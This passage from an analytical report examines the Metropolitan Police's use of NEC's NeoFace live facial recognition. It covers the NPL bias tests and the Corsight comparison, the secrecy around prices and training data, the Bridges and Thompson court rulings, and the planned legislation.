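In 2026 NPL reran its test with software from another company, Corsight, using the same volunteers' footage and filler images. NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports results close to NeoFace's and in some cases slightly better. With a hit rate of 89%, Corsight produced seven false alerts, compared with 12 for NeoFace. At a setting with no false alerts, it recognised 83% of passes by people on the list, compared with 79% for NeoFace.

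These gaps are too small to show that Corsight is better. Three people caused all seven of Corsight's false alerts, so adding or removing one volunteer could have changed the ranking. The test also compared a product NPL examined in 2026 with the version of NeoFace police were using in 2022, and NEC may have improved its software since then.

Corsight's software also produced false alerts more often for Black people than for White people. At a low threshold, its false alert rate was 1.2% overall, 3.5% for Black volunteers and 0.12% for White volunteers. The rate was highest for Black women, at 5%. The bias is therefore not unique to NEC, and the Met could not expect to avoid it just by changing supplier. However, the two tests were not fully independent. Both used the same 111 Black volunteers and the same custody images, so a few people with many lookalikes could have raised both results.

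NPL judged Corsight more strictly than it had judged NeoFace. It checked whether the false alert rate for the worst-affected group was below 1 in 1,000, the usual limit suggested in College of Policing guidance. With a list of 18,000 images and a threshold of 50, Corsight failed because the estimated rate for Black women was about 1 in 375. NeoFace would fail the same check at a threshold of 0.56, where Mansfield's estimate for Black women, adjusted to a list of that length, is about 1 in 500. It would pass at 0.60, where the adjusted estimate is about 1 in 2,600.

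Corsight's threshold of 55 and NeoFace's threshold of 0.60 are on different scales. NIST warns that threshold values depend on the developer, the algorithm and often the version. If NEC updates NeoFace's algorithm, a threshold of 0.64 may no longer give the results that NPL measured, and the Met would need a new test to find out.

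## What the Met and NEC keep confidential

The Met does not disclose what it pays for live facial recognition or some details of its equipment, and NEC does not disclose the data it used to train the algorithm. The Met's reasons for hiding prices are weak, because other public bodies publish similar figures. NEC has better reasons, but judges ruled in a 2020 case about NeoFace that a supplier's secrecy does not excuse a police force from checking the software for racial bias.

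### Prices and equipment

The Met gave its reasons for withholding information in two replies to freedom of information requests in 2023. In June it named NEC and Axis as its suppliers but withheld how much it had paid each of them. In July it released its NeoFace Watch contracts after removing the prices and details such as the number of cameras.

The Met's main argument was that if suppliers knew what it had paid, they could use the figure to price future bids, and the Met would get worse value. This can happen when competition is weak. For example, a company that knew the Met had paid £500,000 last time would have little reason to offer £300,000 if it expected no serious rival. Only two companies bid for the retrospective system in 2021. With more bidders, publishing the price could lead to lower bids, because a cheaper rival would know what it had to beat. The June request asked only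 for the total paid to each supplier. That total may also cover equipment and support, so a competitor could learn little from it about the price of a licence.

Greater Manchester and four other buyers have published what they pay NEC for live recognition, and the value of the Met's own licence contract for retrospective searches is also public. MOPAC disclosed the increase in the retrospective project's budget before NEC had finished the work. Publication might still harm the Met, but the Met needs to explain why its live contracts are different, and it did not do so in either reply.

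In June the Met also argued that criminals could use its spending figures as intelligence about police resources. It is hard to see how the figures would help them, because someone trying to avoid the cameras needs to know where they are, and under its current policy the Met normally announces deployments in advance and puts up signs nearby. In the July reply, the Met gave only commercial reasons for withholding the prices.

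The case for withholding equipment details is stronger, because the number of cameras could help someone estimate how many places the Met can cover at once. But NPL has published the software's settings, including the smallest face it accepts, and the Met publishes the threshold for every deployment. Those details would probably be at least as useful to someone trying to avoid recognition.

The law required the Met to weigh the harm from disclosure against the public interest. The Met accepted that people have an interest in how it spends public money, but justified its refusal mostly by repeating the harm it had already described. It gave no sign in either reply that it had considered releasing a price range or an older total. The refusals reflect the Met's own view of the law, which the Information Commissioner can overrule if a requester complains.

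MOPAC splits its decisions on large contracts into a public Part 1 and a confidential Part 2. In its 2023 decision on the retrospective system, it put the financial detail and the reasons for the two contract increases in Part 2, citing law enforcement, personal data, legal advice and commercial interests. Some of this is easy to defend, since publishing a lawyer's advice in the middle of a project could help anyone who wanted to sue. But the public cannot tell which reason applies to which material. Part 2 stays confidential until the Met has reviewed it at the end of the contract, and the contract's current end date is unknown. MOPAC has released the confidential part of its January 2021 decision with redactions, so these papers can be released eventually, but too late for anyone to influence the purchase.

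### Training data and the Bridges ruling

A face-matching algorithm learns from a large collection of example faces. If too few of them come from one group, the algorithm may be worse at telling members of that group apart. NEC's refusal to release details of its collection became an issue when Ed Bridges took South Wales Police to court over two deployments in Cardiff, in December 2017 and March 2018. The main ruling is the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020).

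Bridges argued that the force had breached the public sector equality duty by failing to consider whether NeoFace Watch might misidentify women and people from ethnic minorities more often. Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, gave expert evidence supporting Bridges. He said that accuracy depended heavily on the training data, and that to check for bias, the force would need to know at least how many men and women the data included, and how many people of each race.

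Paul Roberts, who ran facial recognition products at NEC's British subsidiary, replied that the exact composition, size and sources of the data were commercially sensitive. He said the data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities from around the world, and that NEC had gone to great effort and expense to achieve this. Jain answered that this was not enough to show the software was unbiased, but accepted that he could not say it was biased either, because he had not seen the data.

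Roberts gave an approximate ratio for sex but none for race. A similar figure for race would not have revealed any images or where NEC got them, so it is unclear why the race ratio was too sensitive to share when the sex ratio was not.

The Court of Appeal ruled against the force because it had never checked for unacceptable bias, either directly or through independent verification. The judges did not decide which expert was right. They said NEC's confidentiality "may be understandable", but the force could not delegate its equality duty.

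South Wales Police had two other defences. The first was that officers check every match before acting on it. The judges replied that people also make mistakes when identifying strangers, and that this check gave the force no information about bias in the software. The second was a police officer's review of 290 alerts, in which he saw no sign of bias. Of these alerts, 208 were false. He classed 98.5% of the people wrongly matched as "white north European", and 98% of those correctly matched. But he did not know the ethnic mix of everyone who had passed the cameras, so he could not work out whether any group had a higher error rate. The Met's street records also lack the ethnic mix of everyone who passed its cameras.

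The court did not find that NeoFace was biased. Bridges had not claimed that it was, and the judges had seen no evidence of bias. They also did not order NEC to release its data. They accepted independent verification as an alternative, so police forces could meet the duty without examining the software's internal workings.

### What testing from outside can settle

The Met has chosen to rely on tests of the software's results, such as NPL's, without knowing what NEC trained it on. These tests are more useful than the training data would be to someone walking past a camera, who needs to know how often the software mistakes people like them for someone else. NPL measured those errors directly, for one version of the software at stated settings. Nobody can work out the error rate from the number of faces NEC used. Even a perfectly balanced collection could produce biased software, for example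 if the photographs of one group were of poorer quality.

MOPAC overstated the evidence, though, when it said in 2023 that NEC's algorithm had "uniform demographic performance". It based this on NIST's 2019 tests, but in the same paragraph it cited NPL's study, which had found clear bias against Black volunteers at a threshold of 0.56. This matters for the retrospective system MOPAC was funding, because those searches have no threshold to remove weak matches.

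Testing also cannot show what causes the errors. NPL's watchlists held about equal numbers of Asian, Black and White faces, so an excess of Black faces on the list cannot explain the bias at a threshold of 0.56. The cause could be the training data, the lighting or the image quality. NEC could address the first by retraining the algorithm, and the Met could address the others by changing its lighting or cameras. Even without knowing the cause, the Met can raise the threshold, but it would then miss more matches.

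NPL's results may also be out of date. Roberts said in 2018 that NEC typically released a new version of the algorithm every year. If NEC has kept to that schedule, it has released several since NPL's fieldwork in 2022, though the Met may not have installed them. The Court of Appeal described the equality duty as a continuing one, so the Met would probably need new evidence after a major change to the algorithm. The public could check whether the evidence was current if the Met published the version number with each deployment. NPL has already named the version it tested, so publishing the number would reveal very little about how NEC builds its software.

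### The arguments over NEC's secrecy

NEC argues that its training data is a commercial asset. It says it has spent heavily collecting a representative set of faces, and that a competitor that knew the exact mix and sources could copy the work more cheaply. The Met also has an interest in keeping these details confidential, because some suppliers might refuse to bid for police contracts if they had to publish them.

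Critics respond that trade secrets are unsuited to policing. In *Facial recognition policing*, an article for the campaign group StopWatch, PhD researcher Tyler Dadge asked whether a defendant's right to a fair trial includes learning about the algorithm that led to their arrest. Dadge also warned that police could become dependent on companies that set their own licence fees, and asked who owns the images if a force stops using a product.

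The fair trial argument has limited force for live alerts. Under the Met's policy, an alert alone is not enough to justify an arrest, and once officers have confirmed who someone is, the prosecution should not need the similarity score. The argument would be stronger if prosecutors used a retrospective match to help prove that the defendant was the person in a CCTV image. A defence lawyer would then have good reason to ask how often the software returns the wrong person, but NEC could answer with test results for images of similar quality, without handing over its training data.

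As a compromise, NEC could show its data, or just the totals by race and sex, to an independent tester who agreed to keep them confidential. This would protect NEC from competitors and help the tester find out why errors are more common for some groups. The public would still have to trust the tester, but it already trusts NPL's measurements in the same way.

### Shaun Thompson's case

On 23 February 2024 NeoFace wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community volunteer, with his brother near London Bridge. A court had issued a warrant for the brother for breaching bail, after an allegation that he had seriously injured Thompson. Officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the watchlist but still questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints, according to Holgate and Farbey (2026) in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner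 of Police for the Metropolis*. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight* adds that the stop lasted more than 20 minutes and that officers inspected him for scars and tattoos. Thompson had to show that the software was wrong despite the officers' doubts, which is the weakness in relying on human checks that the Court of Appeal had pointed out in 2020.

The threshold at the time was 0.6. The Met raised it to 0.62 on 11 July 2024 and to 0.64 two weeks later. The judges did not give Thompson's similarity score, so it is unclear whether the higher threshold would have prevented the stop. It might not have, since close relatives can look very alike and the twins in NPL's test scored above 0.7.

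Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, brought their claim in May 2024. The Met then replaced its policy and later paid Thompson an undisclosed sum in settlement. Thompson and Carlo went on to challenge the new policy, arguing that officers still had too much freedom to choose where to use the cameras. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal had also ruled against South Wales Police because its policies did not make clear who could be on a watchlist or where the force could use the technology.

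On 21 April 2026 the High Court rejected the claim. Holgate and Farbey held that the Met's policy set clear enough limits on why, where and against whom officers could use the cameras. They did not decide whether the technology was necessary or proportionate, because the claimants had not asked them to. They also declined to consider permanent cameras, such as those in Croydon, saying that doing so would involve speculation.

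The judges did not examine the algorithm either, and nobody referred them to the text of NPL's report. They relied on a witness statement by Lindsey Chiswick of the Met, who said that NPL had found no statistically significant differences by race or gender. That is true at thresholds of 0.6 and above but not at 0.56. The claimants did not challenge what she said, and they made no claim under the equality duty. The judges said that the claimants' lawyer had "no more than faintly asserted" the risk of racial discrimination.

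The judges did see figures from street deployments. From 1 January to 10 September 2024, 2.1% of alerts were false. For the rest of the year, with the threshold at 0.64, none of the 453 alerts was false. These figures support the Met's decision to raise the threshold but do not show whether errors are more common for some groups.

Sir Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, said the court had been clear that the force's use of the technology was "lawful and supported by strong safeguards" (Biometric Update, *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*). The ruling was a victory for the Met's policy, but it is not evidence that NeoFace treats every race equally. *Bridges* remains the more important ruling on bias and training data. In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) called the claimants' failure to press the equality duty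 a missed opportunity. In *AI and Policing* (2026), a post on the legal blog Panopticon, the barrister Hannah Slarks predicted that discrimination would be "fertile ground" for future claims.

Thompson has said he will appeal, and Big Brother Watch is raising money for it. About two months after the ruling, the appeal was still only planned, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Met Police to roll out permanent static facial recognition cameras* (2026). An appeal on the same grounds would be about the clarity of the policy and unlikely to reveal anything new about the algorithm.

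### The planned law

At that time Parliament had passed no law specifically on police use of live facial recognition. Forces relied on their common law powers, general human rights and data protection law, and their own policies. The Home Office closed a consultation on new rules in February 2026, and Big Brother Watch says the government has committed to putting a legal framework before Parliament.

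It is unclear whether this framework would change what NEC has to disclose. Big Brother Watch, Page and Biometric Update all discuss the planned rules without mentioning any duty on suppliers to reveal training data or to have new versions tested. A duty to test would protect the public more than a duty to reveal training data, because tests would measure the errors people face. To be useful, the tests would have to take place before a force installed a major update and report error rates for each ethnic group at the threshold the force planned to use.
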